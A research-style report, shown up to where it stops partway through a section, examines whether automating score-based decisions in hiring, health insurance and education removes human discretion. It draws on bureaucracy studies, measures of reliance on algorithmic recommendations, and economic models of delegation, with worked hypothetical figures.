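# Does automating metric-driven decisions in hiring, healthcare and education remove human discretion?

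## What discretion means and how metrics already governed these decisions

Employers decide whom to interview, health insurers decide which care to pay for, and schools and universities decide whom to admit, what marks to give and which teachers to keep. Organisations in all three fields have made many of these choices mainly by a score, a target or a formula since long before they bought machine-learning software. Such a choice is a metric-driven decision, whether a clerk with a checklist or a computer applies the metric. Automation changes who or what applies the metric, and sometimes who or what produces it. Whether that takes judgement away from people depends on how much they had before, and on where one looks for it afterwards.

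### Discretion on paper and in practice

Discretion is a person's freedom to choose among permitted outcomes in a case by their own judgement. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, notes that studies of front-line officials often quote the legal scholar K. C. Davis's 1969 definition, under which an official has discretion when the limits that are effective in practice let him choose among "possible courses of action and inaction". Because this includes inaction, a recruiter who leaves an application unopened has used discretion over it. The definition also depends on the limits that are effective in practice, which can be tighter or looser than the written rules.

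Hupe finds that researchers use "discretion" to mean both the freedom that a rule-maker grants and the use that people make of it. This report calls the first formal discretion, the decision-making authority that rules or job descriptions give a person. It calls the second effective discretion, the extent to which that person's judgement actually determines the outcome. A person can have either kind without having much of the other.

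Doctors at US Veterans Administration (VA) hospitals once had discretion in practice that the rules denied them. The VA left outpatient care to private physicians, except when veterans needed a service such as a blood test before an expected admission. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, reports that the hospitals admitted very few of the patients on these "pre-bedcare" lists. When the VA later began to permit outpatient treatment openly, one hospital's new programme took in 148 patients in five months. Of these, 51 came straight from the pre-bedcare list, which shrank from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the exception to treat people as they thought best. The figures come from a single hospital, but the transfers are hard to explain otherwise.

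Dutch student-grant officials were in the opposite position by the early 1980s. They still held formal responsibility for assessing each application, but according to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), they merely pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. In hiring, a recruiter may have formal discretion to interview any applicant but read only the applications that pass a filter, which limits her effective discretion to those applicants.

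### One case, or all of them

Case-level discretion is choice about one applicant, patient or pupil, such as a recruiter's decision to interview a promising applicant without a degree. Rule-level discretion is choice about the metric, model or threshold that an organisation applies to every case, such as a manager's decision to make a degree the minimum requirement. University admissions involve both, since an officer judges each file and a committee decides how much test scores should count in all of them.

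In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to allocate its scarce first doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The decisive judgement was how to weight the factors in the formula, and people made it before considering any individual. According to *Why AI is just automation*, Josh Kroll's essay for the Brookings research institute in Washington, the formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents (doctors in training) got a place in the first round, while senior staff who were working from home were included. After someone raised this with the team in charge, a review added two more residents.

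### Metrics before machine learning

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that software should be compared with a bureaucracy rather than with a wise professional who weighs each case alone. They point out that employers and universities rarely leave hiring or admission to one person acting as he or she sees fit. Instead, they follow formal procedures that give many people a prescribed part in the decision. Bureaucracy arose partly to reduce the inconsistency of individual decision makers.

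In hiring, the metric was often a test with a pass mark. Duke Power, an electricity company, required two general aptitude tests. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against it because the tests disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company had not shown that they related to the jobs. Later, recruiters used software to search applications by keyword, and they might never see an applicant whose CV lacked the chosen word. Metrics also influenced how staff worked without deciding any single case. Lipsky cites the sociologist Peter Blau's study of a public employment agency. Once managers began to judge the agency by its placement rate, its counsellors focused on the people who were easiest to place.

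Health insurers worked from written clinical criteria. A nurse at the insurer would compare a doctor's request with the criteria for, say, a hospital stay, approve it if it fitted and pass it to a physician if it did not. Benchmarks for length of stay gave the usual number of days for a condition, and payment rules could put money behind them: since 1983 Medicare, the US federal programme for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed sum for most admissions according to diagnosis, so an extra day generally costs the hospital. (naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital discharge, later made closeness to a predicted length of stay a target for its staff.)

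Doctors wrote standards for themselves as well. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale traces clinical practice guidelines back to physician groups in the 1960s. The guidelines multiplied until congestive heart failure alone had at least five. Doctors who usually worked for the defence in malpractice suits drafted guidelines that accepted a very wide range of practice, while those who usually worked for plaintiffs drafted strict ones. A guideline narrows what a doctor may do for one patient, but people use discretion in writing guidelines and in choosing among them.

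In education, the metric was test scores. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became US law in 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and imposed consequences on schools that missed their targets. Value-added measures used the scores to rate individual teachers. A statistical model predicts each pupil's score, mainly from earlier scores, and the teacher's value-added is the average difference between the pupils' actual and predicted scores. If a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 63, the teacher's value-added is three points. Some districts, including Houston, used the results in decisions about teachers' jobs, and Houston teachers went to court over their scores.

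These scores seldom displaced a rich personal judgement of teaching. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that principals rarely visited classrooms, and when they did, they gave teachers enough notice to stage a performance. Schools judged teachers by their degrees and by how well they kept order, because both were easy to see. Metrics also do not always lead to worse decisions than the judgement of the people they constrain. Pasquale, a critic of automation in the professions, reports its advocates' example of a county where a nonverbal IQ test brought more minority children into a programme for gifted pupils than nominations by parents and teachers had. Lipsky thought that staff drift towards whatever managers count, but keep a good deal of independence because managers can rarely inspect the quality of the work being counted.

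### Three kinds of automation

Software can take over different parts of a metric-driven decision. Barocas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automation, each of which removes a different kind of human judgement.

An organisation may write an existing rule into code. An employer that has set minimum qualifications for a job can have software reject everyone who lacks them. People still make the rule, and no machine learning is necessary. But automation removes the judgement of whether the rule makes sense in a particular case, because the software can take into account only the facts its designers expected. In one automated system for allotting state-paid caregivers, the form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that a person had none because the person was an amputee. When a policy is vague, programmers must also decide what it means in order to code it, a judgement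 that perhaps nobody planned for.

Often there is no written rule to turn into code. Teachers grade essays by a sense of quality that they could not fully explain. An institution can train a model on essays they have already graded, so that it assigns the marks they would probably give. The model's mark replaces the grader's judgement of the particular essay, and may even out differences between strict and lenient graders. But the model can reach similar marks using different criteria. Good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, so a model that rewards vocabulary may match human marks quite well without checking the logic or the facts.

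Predictive optimisation, as the chapter calls it, derives a new rule from data. In university admissions, the older method has a committee debate how much achievement, character and special circumstances should count. With predictive optimisation, the university chooses an outcome to predict, such as an applicant's average grade if admitted, trains a model on the records of past students, and admits the applicants with the highest predictions. This replaces the committee's debate over criteria and their weights. Most of the argument shifts to the choice of outcome, which has to combine several aims (talent, need, contribution to campus life) into one number.

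The choice of what to predict can go badly wrong, as it did with an algorithm that picked patients for extra care. Its developers used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, who cost less than equally ill patients of other races. Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the health system really did want to cut costs. If so, the result matched its goal, and the problem was the goal itself rather than the technical error that most accounts describe.

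An organisation can apply a model-derived rule automatically or use it to give staff a recommendation, which is a score or proposed action shown to the person who decides. Predictive optimisation can therefore leave case-level discretion formally intact, whereas an automatic rejection rule does not.

### From street level to system level

Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. He also thought their discretion was very hard to abolish, because many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions and people want a teacher or a judge to respond to the individual. Discretion also supports the workers' self-respect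 and the client's belief that the worker can help. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce it, since welfare offices had so many rules that staff could enforce them only selectively. Lipsky was writing about public services, so his argument applies to a company's recruiters or an insurer's reviewers only by analogy.

Bovens and Zouridis described agencies where street-level bureaucrats had disappeared. Dutch student grant officials once knew many of their students personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department decided that one student could pay for his own education after seeing him arrive by car. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the 1980s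 officials had little left to judge. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Ten years later, the typists were also disappearing as students began to enter their own data.

The two scholars call the successive forms street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
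|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Role of information technology | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal regime | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with none in execution |

In the system-level form, designers decide how to turn a law into definitions and decision trees. They can make mistakes, and an administrative court rejected the student-finance system's translation of the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large agencies that settle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they left open whether teaching or nursing would change in the same way. By those criteria, processing insurance claims or first-round job applications looks much closer to processing Dutch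 student grants than teaching does.

### Four possible answers

The evidence has to choose among four answers, which differ partly over whose discretion counts and partly over the starting point.

Automation removes discretion, because judging a case requires a person who can look at it and change the result. When software rejects an applicant or refuses a claim by itself, nobody notices facts that the form has no field for, and a right to object helps only the people who use it.

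Automation moves discretion to the people who choose the outcome, the threshold and the cases that a human will see. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) find in *Automated Discretion* that software developers and data analysts hold this power. At the Dutch tax authority, the computer settles about 90 per cent of 11 million returns a year, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials. This is an example of routing, in which the system chooses which cases a person sees. Kroll's Brookings essay describes a similar shift in lending, where credit scores moved authority from the banker who knew the customer to the underwriting department.

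Discretion survives because people who work with a system often control what goes into it and know things about the case that are not in the system. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in system-level agencies still had room for interpretation, but that technology had hidden it. Pasquale expects professional judgement to remain essential in medicine and teaching, because good practice in both depends on values as well as facts, and even what counts as a cure is disputable. His argument is about what would be lost if professionals were fully replaced, and a hospital or school under pressure to save money might accept that loss.

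One argument is that automation had little discretion left to remove, because managers had already tied decisions to procedures, budgets and targets, and software took over what had become clerical work. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* attributes a version of this argument to commentators on welfare services and contrasts it with Lipsky's doubts that managers ever had such complete control. The dispute is older than the current software, since *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK* (2006) examined how far Lipsky's theory still held after 25 years of reform. To settle it for a given workplace, one would need to know how often the same staff departed from the metric before the software arrived.

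## How to measure discretion when a machine gives a score

The easiest way to measure the discretion that staff have left is to count how often they depart from the score, but that count alone can be badly wrong. In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications. Software rejects 700 before anyone sees them and passes 300 to recruiters, each with a recommendation to interview or reject. The recruiters override 15 recommendations. In 120 of the 300 cases, they would have decided differently if the software had recommended the opposite. In the other 180, their decision would have been the same. People therefore settle 1.5 per cent of all applications if only overrides count, 18 per cent if every decision that did not depend on the recommendation counts, and 30 per cent if every application they reviewed counts.

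### Which cases reach a person

The routing share is the number of cases a person reviews divided by the total the organisation decides. Here it is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30 per cent. At the Dutch tax authority it would be about 10 per cent. Case-level discretion cannot exceed the routing share, because a recruiter cannot use her judgement on an applicant she never sees.

How much discretion the employer gave up also depends on which applicants the software rejected. Recruiters would have had to reject all 700 too if they lacked a licence that the law requires, but if many were borderline, the software made decisions that called for judgment. The employer could find out by adding a random 100 of the 700 to the recruiters' pile without a recommendation. If the recruiters chose to interview four of them, they would probably have interviewed about 28 of the 700.

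### Agreement, deference and overrides

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a person reviewed. With 15 overrides in 300 reviewed recommendations, the rate is 5 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 applications gives 1.5 per cent, but that total includes 700 rejections that nobody had the chance to override.

A rate of 5 per cent is hard to interpret, because a recruiter who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion herself, or may have dropped a different view, or may never have formed one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore look only at cases where the person's own judgement differs from the recommendation:

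reliance = Pr(final decision = recommendation | own judgement ≠ recommendation)

Reliance can be measured only where the recruiters' own view differs from the machine's recommendation. Suppose the recruiters write down their view before they see each of 300 recommendations. If they disagree with 60 and override 15, they have given way in 45 of the 60 cases, and reliance is 75 per cent. If they disagree with only 15 and override all of them, reliance is zero. The override rate is 5 per cent in both scenarios, because the recruiters override 15 of the 300 recommendations each time.

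Laboratory researchers usually ask people for a first view before showing them the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used these steps. Some measures also account for whether the person or the system was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the recommendation when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the system was wrong. Both measures require the right answers, which an experimenter knows but an admissions committee does not. Asking for a first view also makes people form one, which they may not do when the score arrives with the file.

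A trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that judges can often agree with a recommendation without deferring to it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge would see a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9 per cent when the judge did not. Most of the matches in the first group would therefore have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendation.

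Staff may also accept recommendations they disagree with because overrides are scarce. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a given period. She uses one only if the gain exceeds what she expects to get by saving it. Suppose she has two cases left and one override, and overriding in the last case has an even chance of helping, with an average gain of 10 points when it does. Saving the override is then worth 5 points, so she should not use it on the first case for a smaller gain. In records from homelessness services in St Louis, caseworkers overrode recommendations in favour of a type of housing more often when people had recently left it and freed places. This fits the model but doesn't prove it. A low override rate can therefore reflect a shortage of places (or of interview slots) as well as agreement or deference.

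### Varying the score

To separate agreement from deference, one has to know what the same person would have decided if the score had been different. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, call the average difference algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

Y(high) is 1 if the applicant would succeed when officers see the more favourable score and 0 if not. Y(low) is the same for the less favourable score, and E is the average over applicants. If 40 per cent of applicants succeed when officers see the higher score and 30 per cent when they see the lower one, algorithmic sensitivity is 0.10. This definition can be used without knowing which decision was right.

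Nobody can observe both Y(high) and Y(low) for one applicant, since the university decides on each applicant once. Random assignment makes it possible to compare groups instead. If a coin toss determines whether officers see a higher or lower score for each applicant, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else. Officers who defer to the software will then admit more of the applicants shown with higher scores, while officers who merely happen to agree with it will admit about the same share of each group.

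Deliberately making some real applicants look worse would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided this at a selective US university by training two models that were similarly accurate but often scored the same applicant differently, then randomising which model's score the admissions officers saw. They found little sign that the choice of model affected admissions. An organisation that cannot randomise can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, where similar people receive opposite recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that bail judges' release rates fell sharply at such a cut-off.

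Sensitivity depends on how far apart the two scores are. An officer might ignore the difference between a 5 and a 6 out of ten but not between a 2 and a 9. Lee and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a result near zero could mean either that officers give the score little weight or that they give it a lot of weight but discount modest differences. Their method also works only for applicants whom the two models score differently, and most of those were in the middle of the range.

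An average can also hide opposite reactions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use hiring as their example and sort managers' responses into four types. A manager may ignore the recommendation, comply with it, defy it by doing the opposite, or change her mind whenever she receives a recommendation, whatever it is. If equal numbers of managers comply and defy, sensitivity is zero even though the recommendation affects many decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation never moves a decision away from what it recommends. Under this monotonicity assumption, managers either ignore the recommendation or comply with it, so sensitivity to a reversed recommendation is the share of cases that the recommendation decides.

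### The employer's figures together

On that assumption, the invented employer's algorithmic sensitivity is 120 ÷ 300, or 0.40. The other 180 applications would have had the same result whichever way the software leaned, so the recruiters' judgement settled them. All 15 overrides are among the 180. In the remaining 165, the recruiters accepted a recommendation that matched what they would have done anyway. The 285 accepted recommendations therefore consist of 165 cases of agreement and 120 of deference. As a share of all applications,

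cases settled by human judgement = routing share × (1 − AS) = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

| Figure | Calculation | What one might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 15 ÷ 300 = 5% | Recruiters defer on nearly everything they read |
| Overrides among all cases | 15 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5% | Recruiters have almost no influence on who gets an interview |
| Routing share | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | Recruiters' judgement settles three applications in ten |
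| Algorithmic sensitivity | 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40 | Recruiters' judgement settles 60% of applications |
| Settled by human judgement | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% | People have no responsibility for the other 82% |

Without a measure of sensitivity, the employer could not have estimated the figure at 18 per cent. Recruiters who overrode the software 15 times in 300 might have followed every other recommendation blindly, so that their judgement settled only 15 applications, or they might have ignored the software and happened to agree with it 285 times, so that their judgement settled all 300. The share of all applications settled by their judgement could therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 30 per cent.

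The employer needs an experiment to find the number 120. Suppose it gave the 300 applications random recommendations, and the recruiters interviewed 60 per cent of those marked "interview" and 20 per cent of those marked "reject". The difference is 0.40, or 120 applications, although nobody could say which 120. With equal numbers of each recommendation, the recruiters would override 30 per cent of them, against 5 per cent in ordinary use, because they would agree with random advice much less often. Real recruiters would soon notice that the advice was poor and stop trusting it. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, people respond to a recommendation according to how they think the system produces it. Two good models that sometimes disagree therefore make a better experiment than random advice.

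The 18 per cent is a strict count, since many of the 120 would have had the same outcome if the recruiters had seen no recommendation. A recruiter who finds an application evenly balanced and follows the software's recommendation has also used some judgement in deciding when to rely on advice. None of these figures count the rule-level discretion a manager used in choosing the threshold that rejected the 700.

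### Time, and differences between colleagues

Time per case is the interval between opening a case and deciding it. It can be summarised as a median or as the share of decisions made faster than some limit. Hospitals have plenty of this data because their software logs how staff respond to alerts about prescriptions and tests. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* counts a physician's dismissal of an alert in under one second as automatic, because the physician was unlikely to have assessed the content, and uses limits of two and three seconds as a check.

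Clinicians can dismiss an alert hastily, and this still counts as an override, so a high override rate does not prove that they used judgement. Clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, and often have good reason to. A quick dismissal can also be reasonable. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert once and then recognising it on later days: "I just know that this is not relevant to me."

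Spending very little time on a file is good evidence that nobody read it, but spending a long time proves little, since a recruiter can study an application for ten minutes and still just follow the score. It helps to know what else the person looked at. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports that physicians went straight to the patient's record after 33.8 per cent of 616 alerts. However, most of the alerts only conveyed information and may not have called for a look at the record. Physicians went straight to the record after more than half of the alerts that recommended a medication.

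Differences between people's decisions can show whether it matters who decides. We can measure them by the spread (for example, the standard deviation) of decision rates among people who receive comparable cases, after allowing for chance. Suppose three recruiters each receive a random 100 of the 300 applications and interview 20, 30 and 40 of the applicants. The three groups of applicants are alike on average, so most of the gap comes from the recruiters. If the same recruiters interviewed 10, 30 and 50 out of every 100 applicants before they had the software, its recommendations have probably made their interview rates more similar.

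Two recruiters can have equal interview rates and still choose different applicants. Giving both of them some of the same files to assess separately would reveal this. Variation may come from mood or prejudice rather than from judgement worth keeping. Low variation may come from common training as easily as from a common score.

### What overrides achieve

None of the measures so far shows whether human judgement improved anything. The value of overrides is the difference between the results that people achieved and the results that the recommendations alone would have produced. If the outcome is a failure of some kind, such as a new employee leaving within a year,

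value of overrides = failure rate under the recommendations − failure rate under the person's decisions, with both accepting the same share of cases

Suppose a recruiter hires 20 out of 100 applicants and four leave within a year. If five of the software's top 20 would have left, her overrides lowered the share who left by five percentage points. The recruiter and the software must select the same share of applicants, because a recruiter who hired only the five safest would probably see a smaller share leave without being any better at predicting who will. Angelova and colleagues applied this method to bail, comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm.

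Some of the software's top 20 applicants are people the recruiter turned down, and nobody observes how they would have performed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It arises because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone sees.

Outcomes can be checked for some overrides but not others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company whose loan officers decided on very small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could see from the repayment record who was right. When an officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment to record. Suppose that in five of the invented employer's 15 overrides, the recruiters interviewed someone against the software's advice, and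 in the other ten they rejected someone it had recommended. The employer can learn something about the five if it hires them, and could discover that its recruiters were too generous. It cannot discover that they were too strict, because it has no outcomes for the ten they rejected.

One response is for the employer to state the uncertainty openly by calculating the software's record twice, first assuming that all ten rejected applicants would have done well and then assuming that none would have. The true record lies somewhere in that range. D'Amour shows that the range widens with the share of cases that people refuse and the system would accept.

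Where cases reach decision makers more or less at random, differences in leniency help to estimate the missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases many defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour shows roughly what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolate from such differences. The method would not help with the employer's 700 automatic rejections, because no recruiter saw them. The employer would have to hire a few of those applicants to learn about them.

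In their analysis of the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising whether people see the recommendation is enough to measure whether it helps them, despite the missing outcomes. Random assignment gives the two groups the same number of good applicants on average. If recruiters with the recommendation hire 20 more good applicants than recruiters without it, they must also have wrongly rejected 20 fewer. The employer can count the good and bad hires in each group, so it can work out the difference in errors without following up anyone it rejected. The method works only if the recommendation affects results solely through the decision. It would fail if, for example, managers saw new employees' scores and treated them differently as a result. For software deciding alone, the method gives only a range for the difference in errors, because the experiment compares people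 who have the recommendation with people who do not.

Organisations can usually choose how much to rely on an algorithm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, therefore estimates what would have happened if staff had relied on the algorithm slightly more, as well as if it had made every decision.

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result. The law gives bail judges a fairly definite aim, but a university may want a varied class as well as high grades. It may then accept an override that lowers the average grade, which a calculation based on grades would count as a mistake.

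### The minimum record

An institution could compute most of these measures from a table with one row per case. The table must include every case the software receives, even those no person sees, because that total is the denominator of the routing share.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every case, with its score, recommendation, threshold and model version, and whether it went to a person | Routing share |
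| The final decision, and the reason for any override | Override rate |
| Which score or recommendation the person saw, when it appeared, and whether chance determined it | Algorithmic sensitivity |
| When the person opened the case and decided it, and which documents they opened | Time per case |
| Who decided, and how the case came to them | Variation between people |
| The later outcome, marked as unknown where a refusal prevented it | Value of overrides |

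Existing records often lack the information needed to judge overrides. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* could count the overrides in a Korean emergency department but not judge them, because the database held neither the doctors' reasons nor what happened to the patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to monitor response times, reasons for overrides and later safety outcomes instead of relying on a single override rate. Staff would also drift towards any target managers set for that rate.

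To measure algorithmic sensitivity, the institution needs to supplement its logs by varying the recommendation in some cases or by comparing enough cases close to a cut-off. It should also send a small random sample of automatic rejections to reviewers who do not know the software's scores. As a baseline, it should keep the same record, as far as it can, for some months before the software arrives.

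## What economic theory predicts

An organisation that has measured its staff's judgement still has to decide how far to let them use it. Economists treat this as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as an employer or a school, wants good decisions. An agent, such as a recruiter or a teacher, knows more about each case but may want something slightly different. Economic models identify when the principal should let the agent decide, and some also predict how the agent will respond to a recommendation. Because the models rest on assumptions, they cannot show what happens in real workplaces, but each implies results that researchers could look for there.

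### When a manager does better than a rule

The simplest model compares a fixed rule with a manager who decides freely. The manager can be anyone who decides cases, such as a teacher who sets final grades on a scale from 0 to 4. The school could instead use a formula to calculate grades from test results. For each pupil,

right grade = m + s + e

where m is the formula's grade, s is the correction that the teacher's private information calls for, and e is a further correction that nobody knows about. Both corrections average zero and are unrelated to each other. The school's loss is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

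If the school uses the formula, the error is s + e and the average loss is Var(s) + Var(e), where Var stands for variance. If the teacher decides, she makes the correction s but also adds her bias b, the amount by which she would like the grade to exceed the right one. The average loss is then b² + Var(e). Since Var(e) is the same either way, the teacher does better if

Var(s) > b²

In words, letting a manager decide beats a fixed rule when the variance explained by her private information exceeds the square of her bias.

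Suppose the teacher's private information has a standard deviation of 0.3 grade points and she is too generous by 0.2. The variance of her information, 0.09, exceeds her squared bias, 0.04, so the school should let her decide. The school then buys a better model that also uses attendance and coursework, which absorbs two thirds of the variance that only she could explain before. The remaining 0.03 is less than 0.04, which favours the rule. The teacher is as well informed and as biased as before, but the model now captures most of the information that justified tolerating her bias.

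Her grades would move closer to the formula's even if the school let her keep setting them. The average squared gap between her grade and the formula's is Var(s) + b², which falls from 0.13 to 0.07. Someone who saw only the smaller gap might think she had started to defer to the software.

A school that knew about the bias might try to keep using the teacher's information and subtract 0.2 from every grade, but a teacher who expected this would add 0.4. If she instead gave half her pupils 0.2 too much and the other half 0.2 too little, her average bias would be zero, but the loss would still be 0.04 because it depends on the average of the squared bias.

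### When the metric leaves out part of the goal

The better model won because it predicted the right grade itself. Suppose instead that the school wants grades to reflect both what pupils know and how well they argue in class, and that the model predicts only what they know. Of the teacher's 0.09, let 0.04 concern knowledge and 0.05 concern argument. Even a perfect prediction of knowledge absorbs only the 0.04. The remaining 0.05 still exceeds the squared bias of 0.04, so the teacher should go on deciding however accurate the model becomes. (This assumes that the two abilities are unrelated. If they go together, a better prediction of knowledge also absorbs some of what she knows about argument.)

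The school could easily miss this if it checked grades only against pupils' knowledge. The teacher's measured loss would be 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, and the perfect model's would be zero. Measured against everything the school wants, leaving aside what nobody knows, her loss is 0.04 and the model's is 0.05.

An incomplete metric can also change how people work. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. They use the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores as an example. If a school pays for scores, a teacher who spends an hour on class discussion instead of test practice gives up pay, and the larger the bonus, the more she gives up. A school that values discussion may therefore do better with a weak bonus or a plain salary, even if the tests measure knowledge perfectly well.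 Holmström drew the same lesson in his Nobel lecture, which MIT Sloan reported. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who will try to hit them even when the game calls for something else.

This problem existed long before the current software. The employment counsellors Blau studied favoured the people who were easiest to place. But cheap and accurate measurement of one task makes it more tempting to pay or judge people by that task alone. For example, if software times a claims reviewer's every case to the second but nobody checks whether her refusals were right, she has good reason to hurry.

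### The right to decide without the information

So far, the person with the authority to decide has also had the information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a case where one person can have the authority and another the information. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. These correspond to formal and effective discretion. In the model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. If the superior learns how good the projects are, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing and the subordinate proposes one, she approves it, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite is usually worth something to her. He then has real authority, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

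Aghion and Tirole modelled a superior with a human subordinate, but a recruiter with 300 applications and a set of software recommendations is in much the same position as that superior. If she has no time to find out more, approving what the software proposes may be sensible. She has formal discretion, but whoever designed the software has most of the effective discretion. The model predicts that superiors approve proposals without checking more often when they have more cases, when decisions are more urgent, and when they expect the proposals to suit them better. If they expect the proposals to suit them well enough, they do not check at all.

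Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They add that this count needs correcting, because a subordinate may not propose his favourite project if he knows it will be refused. For example, a recruiter may stop putting forward unusual applicants because her manager has always turned them down. The manager would then refuse fewer of her choices, but she would have no more discretion than before.

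Control also affects how much anyone bothers to learn. The subordinate gets his way only if he is informed and the superior is not, so the more she knows, the less reason he has to investigate. Suppose that the best applicant for a vacancy is worth 100 to an employer and that the recruiter's favourite is worth 80 on average. The employer installs software that identifies the best applicant in a share E of vacancies and gives no answer in the rest. The recruiter finds a suitable applicant with probability e, which depends on her effort. The employer's average result is

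100 × E + 80 × (1 − E) × e

If the burden of the recruiter's effort rises with the square of e, she will choose e = 1 − E, so she works in proportion to her chance of having the final say.

| Software finds the best applicant | Recruiter finds a suitable applicant | Employer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 80 |
| In 40% of vacancies | 60% | 69 |
| In 75% of vacancies | 25% | 80 |
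| In 90% of vacancies | 10% | 91 |

Even if the software is free, the employer is better off with it only if it succeeds in more than three quarters of vacancies. The exact figure depends on the invented costs. The dip in the middle occurs because the recruiter makes less effort, and it would disappear if the recruiter worked equally hard whatever the software did.

A superior can preserve a subordinate's effort by credibly promising not to interfere. Giving the subordinate formal authority makes the promise credible, as does giving the superior too many subordinates to supervise. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisation in their model always overloads its superiors to some extent. Cheap software weakens this promise because it lets a busy superior examine every case.

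Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation may also need a person to put effort into learning about the options. When it needs that effort, it is more likely to let the person decide. It also invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt one that is biased. Deliberately choosing a worse system can make sense, as in the table above, where an employer should refuse the software that succeeds in 40 per cent of vacancies even if it is free.

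The argument matters most where people have to work to get information. A recruiter learns little about an applicant without an interview, and she may skip it if the software will decide anyway. A teacher who has taught a class for a year already knows the pupils, and she would still know them if she no longer decided their grades.

Staff may also withhold what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does not pass on information that would help her investigate, because she might then overrule him. By the same logic, a nurse who expects the hospital's software to shorten her patients' stays may leave helpful details out of its forms, in which case her information would stay private partly because of the software.

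### Discretion within limits

Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, looks for the best arrangement an organisation can choose between a strict rule and full discretion. In the model, a firm hires a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm and its hiring manager both see every applicant's test result, but only the manager knows how the interviews went. She cares about quality, as the firm does, but is also biased for or against each applicant. The firm cannot check her impressions and does not pay her by results, but it can limit the share of applicants she accepts at each test score.

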